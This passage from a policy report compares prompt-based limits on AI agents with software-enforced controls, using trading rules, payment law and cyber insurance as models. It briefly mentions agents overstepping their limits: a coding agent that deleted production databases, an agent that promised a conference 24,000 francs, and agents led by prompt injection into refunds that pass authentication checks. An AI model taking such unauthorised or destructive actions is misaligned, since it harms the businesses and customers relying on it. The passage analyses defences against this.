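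Those doubts seem justified for the choice between a prompt and an enforced limit. A court can rule on that choice only after somebody has suffered a loss, sued and refused to settle. Courts also decide cases more slowly than developers replace their models. In the Tesla case, the verdict came more than six years after the crash.

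## Which existing rules already turn on an enforced technical control?

Under product liability law, a court decides after a loss whether a company should have built a limit into its software. Some trading and payment rules settle that question in advance. US securities law bars a broker from sending orders to an exchange without automated checks. EU payment law, US law on business bank transfers and the card networks' contracts all assign fraud losses based partly on which company had a working control.

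### Orders that a broker must refuse

Only a member of a stock exchange can trade on it directly, so investors trade through brokers. By 2010 some brokers were letting fast-trading customers send orders to the exchange under the broker's identifier without passing through the broker's systems. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the document in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its Market Access Rule, notes that some of these brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that they had proper controls. The SEC worked out what a faulty trading program could do in two minutes at 1,000 orders a second, with an average order of 300 shares at $20:

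1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker's controls to be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "by rejecting orders". The controls must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that look like duplicates. They must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some checks that another registered broker can do better. The broker must review the system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the system complies.

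The SEC lets each broker set its own thresholds, because a broker for small investors needs different limits from one that serves high-speed traders, but the broker must be able to defend them. The SEC also requires only some checks to happen before an order goes out. Brokers must check beforehand whether trading in the stock has been halted, for example, but they look for market manipulation by monitoring trades afterwards.

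Several firms argued that exchanges should run the checks, because every order reaches an exchange anyway. The SEC allowed brokers to use tools that exchanges provide but kept primary responsibility with the broker.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a technician who had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that now activated the new code on the other servers activated Power Peg instead.

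Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest Power Peg, so when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending small orders and did not stop. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks and ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion.

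The unwanted positions built up in a Knight account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had linked the limit to any software that could stop orders. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those too.

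The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule. Among other violations, the SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on orders just before they left for the market and relied on financial controls that could not block an order. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The $2 million cap was, in effect, only an instruction, because no program enforced it.

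The rule had applied to Knight for about a year when the loss occurred, and it did not prevent it. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the program that sent orders malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice. The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can hardly have been other brokers' main reason to improve their checks.

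*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the last part of the rule to take effect, in November 2011. The checks delayed orders slightly and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Firms that offer to buy and sell shares then had more time to update their prices, and trading became cheaper for everyone who dealt with them. This answers the common objection that the delay from mandatory checks must make a market worse, but it does not show how many runaway orders the rule has stopped.

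### The CFTC's principles

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed a more detailed rule, Regulation AT, in 2015 but later abandoned it. The rule would have required trading firms, the brokers that clear their trades, and exchanges to use the types of control it listed. Some trading firms would also have had to register and hand over their source code without a subpoena.

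The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records a 3–2 vote to drop the plan. Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that the plan would have "frozen in time" controls chosen in 2015, although markets and computers had since changed a great deal. He thought exchanges understood their own risks better than the regulator did.

The replacement passed 4–1, according to the Jim Hamilton securities law blog (2020). The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) sets three principles for exchanges, which must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions, apply risk controls to every electronic order before it trades, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the principles too imprecise to enforce. The CFTC replied that it had enforced broad principles before, citing a 2019 case against the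 Options Clearing Corporation, a clearing house.

The two agencies' approaches are similar, despite the labels "principles" and "prescription." Both require software to check an order before it trades, and neither would accept a policy manual instead. Both also judge the software by whether its design is reasonable. They disagree about who should run the checks. The CFTC also refused to write a list of techniques, which is a sensible precedent for AI agents because a list of approved guardrails from even two years ago would already look dated.

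### Strong authentication in the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, generally requires a bank to use *strong customer authentication* when a customer pays online. The customer must prove their identity with at least two independent elements from these three categories: something they know, something they have and something they are. A password plus a code from a registered phone would qualify.

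Article 74 of the directive makes liability for an unauthorized payment depend on this control. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the customer loses nothing unless they acted fraudulently. A careless customer can therefore still get the money back, because the bank did not use the required means of stopping the thief. If the shop or its payment provider did not accept strong authentication, it has to compensate the customer's bank.

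When the bank did use strong authentication, a grossly negligent customer may have to bear the loss, but the bank pays first. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) describes a woman in Poland who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, she entered her login details, and the thief took about €700. Her bank refused a refund, calling her grossly negligent. In October 2026 the court held that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. The bank can then try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove gross negligence.

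The evidence on fraud is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of the liability rule. A joint 2024 report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required. Cross-border payments also differ in other ways, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to authentication.

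A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these rules. It keeps the duty to use strong authentication. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the agreed text tightens that duty and requires banks to adapt their checks to customers' behaviour. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal also kept the customer's protection in Article 74, but the final text may not keep it in the same form. A European Parliament committee approved the regulation on December 1, 2026, and the full Parliament is due to vote on December 14. The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force.

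The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) describes another control in the text. Customers will be able to cap each payment, or their total payments over a period, and the bank may not change the cap on its own. If a customer raises a cap by phone or app, the increase takes effect after four hours by default. The customer can shorten or remove this delay, but that change is also delayed. Someone who talks a customer into raising the cap therefore cannot empty the account at once. A shop could similarly delay increases to its agent's refund limit if the agent, or anyone writing to it, might be able to change that limit.

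The regulation also covers checks that rely on judgment. In *The monitoring you have to prove*, a payments specialist's commentary on the compromise text, Berryman (2026) explains that a card issuer could no longer rely only on the customer having passed an authentication challenge. The issuer would have to refund the payment if it could not show that its fraud monitoring ran. Finologee, a payments software vendor, describes a related idea from the negotiations, that an honest customer should not pay if the bank had good reason to suspect fraud and let the payment through. Running a fraud model would then do little to protect the bank if nobody acted on its warnings.

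### Two hacked companies and their banks

US law reached a similar position on business accounts through Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model bank-transfer law that the states have enacted. Federal law covers most consumer transfers. Under Article 4A, a bank normally bears the loss from a transfer its customer did not authorise. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable *security procedure* for verifying payment orders and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The bank must also have followed any written instruction from the customer restricting which orders it could accept.

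The judge decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable. Under Section 4A-202, the judge considers the customer's wishes, the size and pattern of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use.

In May 2009 thieves sent six transfers totalling about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a building company in Maine. They had Patco's login details and the answers to its security questions. The bank's software gave the first transfer a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, whereas Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214. Nobody at the bank reviewed the score or called Patco. The bank recovered some of the money, which left a loss of about $345,000.

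In *Patco Construction Co. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the First Circuit held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. The bank asked security questions for every payment over $1, which gave malware on a customer's computer many more chances to record the answers than asking only for large payments would have. The bank had also bought software that detected the fraud, but had not arranged for anyone to respond. The court left open whether Patco had failed in duties of its own.

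*Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014) reached the opposite result. Choice, a Missouri company that held money for property sales, lost $440,000 in March 2010 after malware captured an employee's login details. Its bank had offered "dual control", which requires a second employee with a separate password to approve each transfer. Choice had refused it in writing, partly because sometimes only one person was in the office. It had also declined a daily limit on transfers. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, left the loss with Choice. Article 4A treats even a weaker procedure as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by the payments that passed it.

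The result resembles New York's rule on optional safety equipment, under which a maker may avoid liability if the buyer knowingly turned down a guard. When a shop insists on keeping the refund limit in the prompt, a supplier might similarly protect itself by offering a limit in the payment system, explaining it, and getting the refusal in writing. The amount of fraud Article 4A prevents is much harder to estimate, because banks improved their security over the same years for many other reasons.

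### Chip cards

The card networks used contracts instead of legislation to shift liability for counterfeit cards. A thief can copy the fixed data on a magnetic stripe onto a blank card, but a chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copy of an old code is useless. US banks and shops were slow to pay for chips. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually absorbed the loss when someone used a counterfeit of it in a shop. From then on, the loss fell on the shop's side if a thief copied a chip card and used the copy at a terminal that could read only stripes. If both sides had chip technology, or neither did, the issuer still paid.

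Shops could keep their old terminals and accept the risk, as a café that rarely saw fraud might. Even so, Visa counted about 400,000 US locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and over 3 million three years later. It also reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip terminals fell by more than three-quarters in the same period.

Much of the fraud moved online, where nobody inserts a card. In a 2018 study, the Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, so total losses went up. Online shopping was also growing, so thieves' change of method probably explains only part of the increase.

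The change also hurt shops that had tried to comply. In 2016 two Florida retailers sued the card networks, alleging that they had bought chip terminals but were charged for fraud while waiting for the certification needed to turn the terminals on. Petrol stations, where replacing a pump's card reader is expensive, received extensions until 2021.

### How far agents fit the pattern

These rules work because software can recognise the action each one regulates, the action must pass through a particular point, and the rule applies to a company that can put a control at that point.

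| Rule | Action | Where the control sits | Who can install it | Consequence of not having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | Sending an order to an exchange | The broker's last system before the exchange | The broker | A penalty, even if nobody loses money |
| EU strong authentication | Paying online | The bank's approval of the payment | The bank, with the shop's cooperation | The bank or the shop's side bears the loss |
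| Article 4A | Transferring money from a business account | The bank's acceptance of the order | The bank, with the customer's agreement | The bank bears the loss |
| Chip-card shift | Paying by card in a shop | The card and the terminal | The issuer and the shop | The side without chip technology bears the loss from counterfeits |

A refund agent fits all three conditions, because the shop or its supplier can cap refunds in the payment system. The Market Access Rule already covers an agent that trades shares through a US broker, because the rule applies to the broker's orders whether a person or a model produced them. Deleting a production database is also easy to define and to block at the database.

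A general coding agent fits less well because it can reach the same result in many ways. The agent that promised a Swiss conference 24,000 francs did not fit at all, since it only wrote a message.

The payment rules are also of limited use for agents, because passwords, chips and phone codes mainly establish who is paying or whether the card is real. A shop's agent that follows a prompt injection still uses the shop's genuine credentials, so it would pass every such check it can complete. The law may treat the payment as authorised, much as the new EU regulation generally does when a customer sends money to a stranger posing as a relative, although the regulation makes an exception when the stranger poses as the customer's own bank. The Market Access Rule is the better model here because its limits apply to what the order would do, even when the sender is genuine.

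Companies that deploy agents are also much harder to reach than brokers, which are licensed and comparatively few. The card networks influenced millions of small shops because any shop that wanted to take cards had to sign a contract that bound it to their rules. Nobody has a contract with every company that deploys an agent, but payment processors do have one with every shop whose agent can send refunds through them.

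## What do insurers require, and does it reduce losses?

Insurers can bind companies through contracts, much as card networks did with small shops. A company that wants cover has to answer the insurer's questions and accept its conditions. If the insurer misjudges the answers, it pays the claims, so it has its own reason to find out which controls work. *Underwriting* is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. If underwriters charged the shop less for cover when its refund limit was in the payment system rather than in a prompt, many shops would move the limit without any new law.

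### How multi-factor login became a condition of cover

Insurers began selling cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and low limits. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 gave them enough claims to set prices with more confidence, according to Allen (2026) in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. But *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020), a study of the information that underwriters and claims staff use, still described the field as in its infancy, with open questions about how to assess a customer's risk.

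Ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to restore them, then surged. Fitch, a credit rating agency, calculated that claims and the cost of defending them rose to 73% of premiums on standalone US cyber policies in 2020, from an average of 42% over the previous five years. Marsh, an insurance broker, found that US cyber insurance prices were 130% higher in late 2021 than a year before.

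Many attackers got in with a stolen password. In late April 2021, attackers entered Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast, through an old remote-access account that required only a password. They deployed ransomware in May, and the company shut the pipeline for days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. *Multi-factor login* makes a stolen password harder to use by requiring a second proof of identity, as EU banks do for online payments. It is an enforced control because the login system blocks anyone who has only the password, whereas a rule against sharing passwords works only if all staff follow it.

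By 2022 many insurers refused to quote for companies without multi-factor login, or offered them less cover at a higher price. They also asked about offline backups, software updates and programs that isolate infected computers. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, notes that applicants now receive a long questionnaire and pay lower premiums if they have good safeguards.

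Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that insurers could have demanded this years earlier. When insurers compete hard for business, none wants to be the strict one, because an applicant who dislikes a condition can go to a rival. An agreed minimum would have removed that option, and Trout and colleagues think it might have made the ransomware surge less severe. They expect the same problem with agents, and want a recognised minimum for least privilege in the tools and data an agent can use. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for agents and would benefit from such standards. The co-authors include staff of the insurer QBE, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

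### Two disputes over a promised control

In 2022, International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for a cyber policy. Its chief executive signed an *attestation*, a statement that a control is in place, for multi-factor login on remote access and administrators' accounts. Ransomware hit the company soon after the policy began. Travelers investigated and alleged that the company had used multi-factor login only on its firewall and not on the server the attackers entered.

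In *Travelers v. International Control Services*, filed that July, the insurer asked a federal court to declare the policy void from the start. The manufacturer agreed within two months and got no cover for the attack. No judge decided whether the attestation was false or whether it mattered enough to void the policy, so the case is more a warning to applicants than a precedent.

In *Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health System* (2015), an insurer sued a customer over security controls the customer had promised to maintain. In late 2013, about 32,500 patients' records from Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, were open to anyone on the internet. Patients sued, and Columbia Casualty funded a $4.125 million settlement while reserving the right to recover the money. The policy excluded losses caused by a failure to "continuously implement" the controls described in the application. Columbia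 alleged that Cottage had, among other things, left default settings in place and failed to check for security updates, which it had said it did. A federal judge dismissed the suit without ruling on the exclusion, because the policy required the two sides to try mediation first.

Both disputes could easily recur with agents. Suppose the insurer asks the shop on its application, "Does your agent have a refund limit?" A shopkeeper who wrote "never refund more than $500" in the prompt could honestly tick "yes". The insurer would then set its price believing the limit was enforced, and after a loss the two would argue about what "limit" meant. A better question would be "Which system rejects a refund above $500?" A shop that puts a limit at one gateway but gives its agent a second route to the payment system would be in much the same position as the manufacturer with its firewall.

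An exclusion like the one in Cottage Health's policy would be harsh on such a shop. If a software update added a refund tool that bypassed the limit, the shop could lose its cover without ever noticing the change. Such clauses give policyholders a strong reason to maintain their controls, but they also take cover away from careless policyholders, who are among the most likely to need it.

### Did the required controls reduce claims?

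In 2023 Marsh McLennan, parent company of the insurance broker Marsh, compared customers' answers to its security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by replacing unsafe default settings, were about 5.6 times less likely to have a cyber incident than those that did not. For multi-factor login the figure was only 1.4, a reduction of roughly 30%, and it applied only to companies that used it for all remote access, all administrators' accounts and all critical data.

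Researchers at Microsoft (Meyer, Romero and colleagues, 2023) found that multi-factor login cut the risk of an account takeover by about 99%, compared with Marsh McLennan's 30% from the same year. Microsoft's researchers looked at single accounts, while Marsh McLennan looked at whole companies, where an attacker who fails at one account can try an unprotected one, a software flaw or a supplier. The company-wide figure is more relevant to an insurer, which covers the whole company. A refund limit might likewise stop nearly every oversized refund but reduce the shop's total losses from its agent by much less.

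Neither of Marsh McLennan's figures proves that the control caused the difference. A company that hardens its servers probably also has more security staff, newer equipment and a more attentive board, and any of these could explain its lower claims. The companies also supplied the answers themselves. The figures could also understate a control's effect, because a company may install multi-factor login after an attack, and because insurers had already turned away some of the worst applicants.

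Newer claims data avoid the problem of self-reporting but not the others. The cyber insurer Coalition, which scans its customers' systems from the internet, reported in 2024 that customers with an exposed Cisco ASA device, a kind of firewall, were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. Its scans could not detect everything else that distinguished the companies with these devices. Coalition also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells security services to customers who want to fix such problems.

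Insurers' improved loss ratios after 2021 are even weaker evidence. A loss ratio is claims divided by premiums, so doubling prices halves it even if no customer's security changes. Insurers have the data for a better test. Policies renew on different dates, so when an insurer introduces a requirement, some customers must meet it months before others. Comparing the two groups' claims during those months would give a much closer estimate of the requirement's effect.

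Some academics doubt that insurers improve security much. Allen summarises a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who conclude that cyber insurance largely failed as a regulator. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they arguably also financed the criminals. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that after a breach, the victim's lawyers often keep the investigators' findings confidential, or ask for no written report, in case the other side in a lawsuit obtains it. Insurers then pay the claim without learning which control failed.

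The evidence from medicine is more encouraging. From the 1980s, American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers pooled the files of closed claims, worked out what had gone wrong and wrote safer practices. According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who adopted these got premium reductions of 15 to 25%, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better monitoring equipment spread over the same years, so the fall wasn't all due to the insurers. But the malpractice insurers had a detailed account of how each injury happened, and cyber insurers mostly lacked anything comparable.

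The disagreement extends to AI. The Institute for Law & AI has published the case that insurers push customers towards safer practice because lower risks mean cheaper premiums, more customers and fewer payouts. It has also published the argument that insurers are unlikely to model many of the most significant AI risks accurately or to get customers to reduce them. Both could be right about different losses. Wrongful refunds happen often enough for insurers to count them and are cheap enough to prevent, but there is no series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

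### The standard exclusions of January 2026

Many insurers began to exclude AI from coverage altogether before they could reward better controls on agents. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, effective in January 2026.

| Form | Policy it amends | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
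|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

These forms apply whatever controls a business puts on its agent. If the shop's agent gives a customer bad advice about repairing the kettle and he burns his hand, CG 40 47 excludes the claim, however well the shop had restricted the agent. The insurer has no reason to ask about the shop's controls, because it will not pay if they fail.

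More than 60 insurance groups filed with state regulators to adopt AI exclusions in 2026, and Allen reports that the regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. A filing does not always lead to an exclusion. AIG, for example, filed for the option but said it had no plans to use it. Some insurers wrote their own, broader terms. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint. Phillips (2026) objects in *Viewpoint*, an Insurance Journal opinion piece, that broad exclusions let an insurer contest a claim because an AI tool was involved, even if human error was the main cause.

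Other policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this *silent cover*, because the policy may pay for a loss that nobody considered when setting the premium. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for AI risks. It finds the broadest exclusions in policies that protect directors and employers. However, Allen cites advice given to security chiefs after the attack on Hugging Face to check how their cyber policies define a "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may not pay for what an agent did.

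The shop would probably have trouble insuring its $5,000 refund under any policy. General liability policies cover injury and damage to other people, so they would not pay for the refund even without an exclusion. Allen notes that covering lost financial assets requires a separate crime policy, which most companies do not buy. A single refund might also fall below that policy's deductible. Insurance matters more for a large attack, or for an agent that deletes a customer's records.

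In July 2026 Verisk, ISO's parent company, confirmed that it was working on exclusions specifically for AI agents. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the cyber insurers reviewing their policies because of autonomous agents, according to CeFPro's *Rogue AI Forces Cyber Insurers to Rewrite Risk* (2026).

### Specialist cover

A few companies sell insurance written for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* puts their coverage limits at $2 million to $50 million and their yearly premiums at a few hundred to several hundred thousand dollars. Armilla covers up to $25 million for risks including false statements by a model and poor performance. Testudo's policy covers lawsuits over generative AI. AIUC covers up to $50 million, and its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes voice software. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing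 lines.

Unlike a cyber questionnaire, Munich Re's aiSure leaves the choice of controls to the customer. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular AI system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. A customer with a strong model and a well-tested prompt might therefore do as well as one with an enforced limit. This kind of policy suits errors that occur steadily in ordinary use. It suits attacks less well, because an agent that makes no mistakes in 10,000 routine conversations may still be fooled by a malicious message.

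### Does any insurer rank an enforced limit above a prompt?

AIUC probably comes closest to basing premiums on enforced controls. It sells cover only to companies certified against AIUC-1, its own standard for agents, and has outside testers evaluate them every quarter. The first version of AIUC-1, published in 2025, required companies to limit the systems an agent can reach and to restrict unsafe tool calls. A company that relied on a prompt alone would struggle to meet these requirements. But the certificate also covers many other matters, such as privacy and accountability, and a company either has it or does not. Requiring it is therefore different from charging one certified shop less than another because the first caps refunds in its payment system.

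Allen reports that Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover. Governance can mean a committee, a written policy or staff training, and a company could do well on all three while its agent has unrestricted access to the production database.

CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, gives a more promising list. Snape reports in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* that CyberCube sees insurers watching whether agents have only the access they need, whether safeguards apply before a high-impact action such as deleting data, and whether the company using them can detect odd behaviour. The first is an enforced control, but "safeguards" could include a prompt. This is also a vendor's account of what interests its customers, and doesn't show that insurers make these controls a condition of a policy.

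In *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explicitly rank enforced controls above instructed ones. They propose scoring each use of AI from 0 to 3 on three criteria: whether an enforceable boundary restricted the system, whether records can show what it did, and whether an insurance policy covers the loss. A boundary that exists only in a prompt or a written policy scores 0, because the agent can still carry out the forbidden action. A software-enforced control can score 2 once it is in regular use and monitored, and 3 if the company also checks continuously for ways around it. Human approval counts only as partial evidence.

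A system is scored against misuse by a legitimate user, errors by the model, and manipulation from outside, and its boundary score is the lowest of these. If a shop's payment limit stopped honest mistakes but not an attacker, its boundary score would be its score against outside manipulation. PocketOS, the company whose coding agent deleted its production databases, scores 0. Leung and colleagues call a risk ready for insurance only if it scores at least 2 on all three of their scales, so a system with perfect records but no boundary would not qualify.

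Leung and colleagues also raise the objection that insurers routinely cover careless people without requiring a machine to stop them from being careless. They answer that an agent can act much faster than an employee, often with wider access, and without the personal accountability that makes people cautious. That seems right for an agent that can delete a database in seconds, but less so for one that drafts letters for a person to send. The scoring system is their own proposal, and they illustrate it with three past incidents but don't test whether the scores predict claims.

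Most insurers were not yet making such fine distinctions in early 2026. In February, Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, wrote that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market had found that underwriters collected little information about customers' use of AI. Trout and colleagues estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. Their recommendation that the industry develop a rating schedule for agents, like the one US insurers use to grade towns' fire protection, suggests that no common schedule existed yet.

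Underwriters may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's believed their policyholders managed it adequately, but only one in five companies in a separate Deloitte survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The samples differ, so the comparison is only a rough indication.

### Harbor's combination of blocking and cover

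An insurer could avoid relying on customers' answers by operating the control itself. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October 2026 to try this. According to Insurance Business's *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

Under this arrangement, Harbor has a good reason to block well because it pays when something gets through. It would also learn from the attempts it blocked, such as an agent trying to pay $5,000 and failing. A claims department never sees those attempts, and an insurer that only reads questionnaires wouldn't know about them either.

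Harbor can block only the calls that pass through its software, so a customer would still have to close other routes to its payment system. The value of the blocking also depends on whether exact rules or a model decides which calls are bad. An insurer that pays for every mistake has a reason to block too much, because it covers wrongful refunds while the shop has to deal with customers whose legitimate refunds failed. Harbor has no published claims record yet.

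### Do insurers' exclusions slow adoption?

Allen thinks insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in America, and that they regulate mainly by withdrawing. In his view, companies will treat an activity they cannot insure as if the law had banned it. Earlier technologies got a better bargain. Building owners, for instance, could get fire insurance if they met fire codes, whereas most companies that use AI cannot yet obtain cover by adopting particular controls. Allen has four proposals:

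1. The government should build a database of AI incidents at NIST. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, and a new law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. State and federal officials should agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each line of insurance covers AI. Lloyd's did the last of these for cyber risk from 2019.
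3. Congress should prepare a backstop for catastrophic losses. Companies would bear an initial loss, the industry would share a further layer, and the government would pay only beyond that, as with nuclear accidents.
4. Governments should license independent organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards, and speed up work on the standards.

The database would be the most useful for showing whether enforced limits are worth a lower premium, provided each report recorded which control failed. An underwriter would learn little from a report that an agent paid a refund wrongly unless it also recorded whether the limit was in a prompt or a payment system. Connecticut has already enacted a version of the fourth proposal. From July 2027 it may license up to five verification organisations in a pilot, and courts can consider their findings. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this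 idea, paid for Allen's research. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that companies which choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers and restrict their financial ties to the companies they check.

His claim that exclusions slow adoption is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In the survey figures that Trout and colleagues cite, 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they were concerned about errors and malfunctions, which insurance would not prevent. Business spending on advanced AI grew more than 300% in 2025, the year insurers prepared their exclusions. AIUC estimates that the lack of good insurance could cost the US economy $200 billion over a decade, but it calculated that figure by changing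 a country-readiness score in an International Monetary Fund forecast, without measuring how companies behave when they lose cover.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and predict that a dedicated market will grow as it did for cyber risk. Allen accepts that specialist insurers have appeared without government help, but expects them to take too long. If he is right, small companies that use somebody else's model have the most to lose, because they cannot negotiate better terms with the model's developer or easily find specialist cover.

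### Why the difference is hard to price

The basic premium for a risk is how often the loss happens multiplied by how much it costs, plus the insurer's expenses and a margin for a very bad year. With AI agents, every part of this calculation is uncertain. Allen notes that losses and claims over false content from AI systems have ranged from Air Canada's C$812 to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. An average over that range gives an underwriter little help.

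Suppose that 2% of shops with a limit in the prompt make a claim each year, compared with 1% of shops with a limit in the payment system. (The rates are invented.) For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level of significance, an insurer would need this many shops of each kind for a year:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

A large insurer has that many customers, but it would first have to record which of them enforce their limits. It would also have to account for other differences between careful and careless customers, which is the problem that weakens Marsh McLennan's figures.

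Insurers have sometimes priced risk well with almost no claims history. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers in the early years of nuclear power estimated one serious accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a US government report estimated one per 20,000 years. Later experience showed that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. They had engineers who could study a reactor that would run for decades with few changes. Insurers could similarly test an agent, and Trout and colleagues recommend using test results in place of missing claims data.

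An agent can change a lot during a one-year policy, however. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, which would make it eight times as long by the end of the policy. The shop might also change the agent's model, add tools or rewrite its prompt. A claims rate for prompts would go out of date with each new model, but a working $500 limit in the payment system would still reject a $5,000 refund. An underwriter may therefore find the enforced limit easier to price, even when a new model follows prompts very well.

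Three developers supply the models for over 80% of business deployments, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $20,000 to an attack on its agent. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay for about ten shops, or $200,000, in a typical year. If all the shops use one model and are vulnerable to the same attack, the insurer instead faces a 1% chance each year of paying $20 million at once. The expected yearly cost is still $200,000, but the insurer has to hold or borrow enough capital to survive the $20 million loss.

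If each shop's payment system also capped total refunds at $2,000 a day, and staff noticed the attack within a day, the worst-case loss would fall to $2 million. The caps would hold even if every model failed, so an insurer could value them for limiting losses across its whole portfolio as well as at each shop.

That benefit shrinks if all the shops buy their limits from the same supplier. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A flaw in a widely used gateway for agents could likewise remove every shop's limit on the same day, or block every legitimate refund.

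## Do security and AI standards distinguish the two kinds of control?

Underwriters, regulators and government buyers usually take their definitions of a security control from published standards, so they are more likely to give credit for an enforced limit if those standards recognise it. Security standards have long separated rules for people from limits in software, but their drafters had employees in mind, and an agent's prompt has some features of both kinds of control.

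### Access enforcement and rules of behaviour

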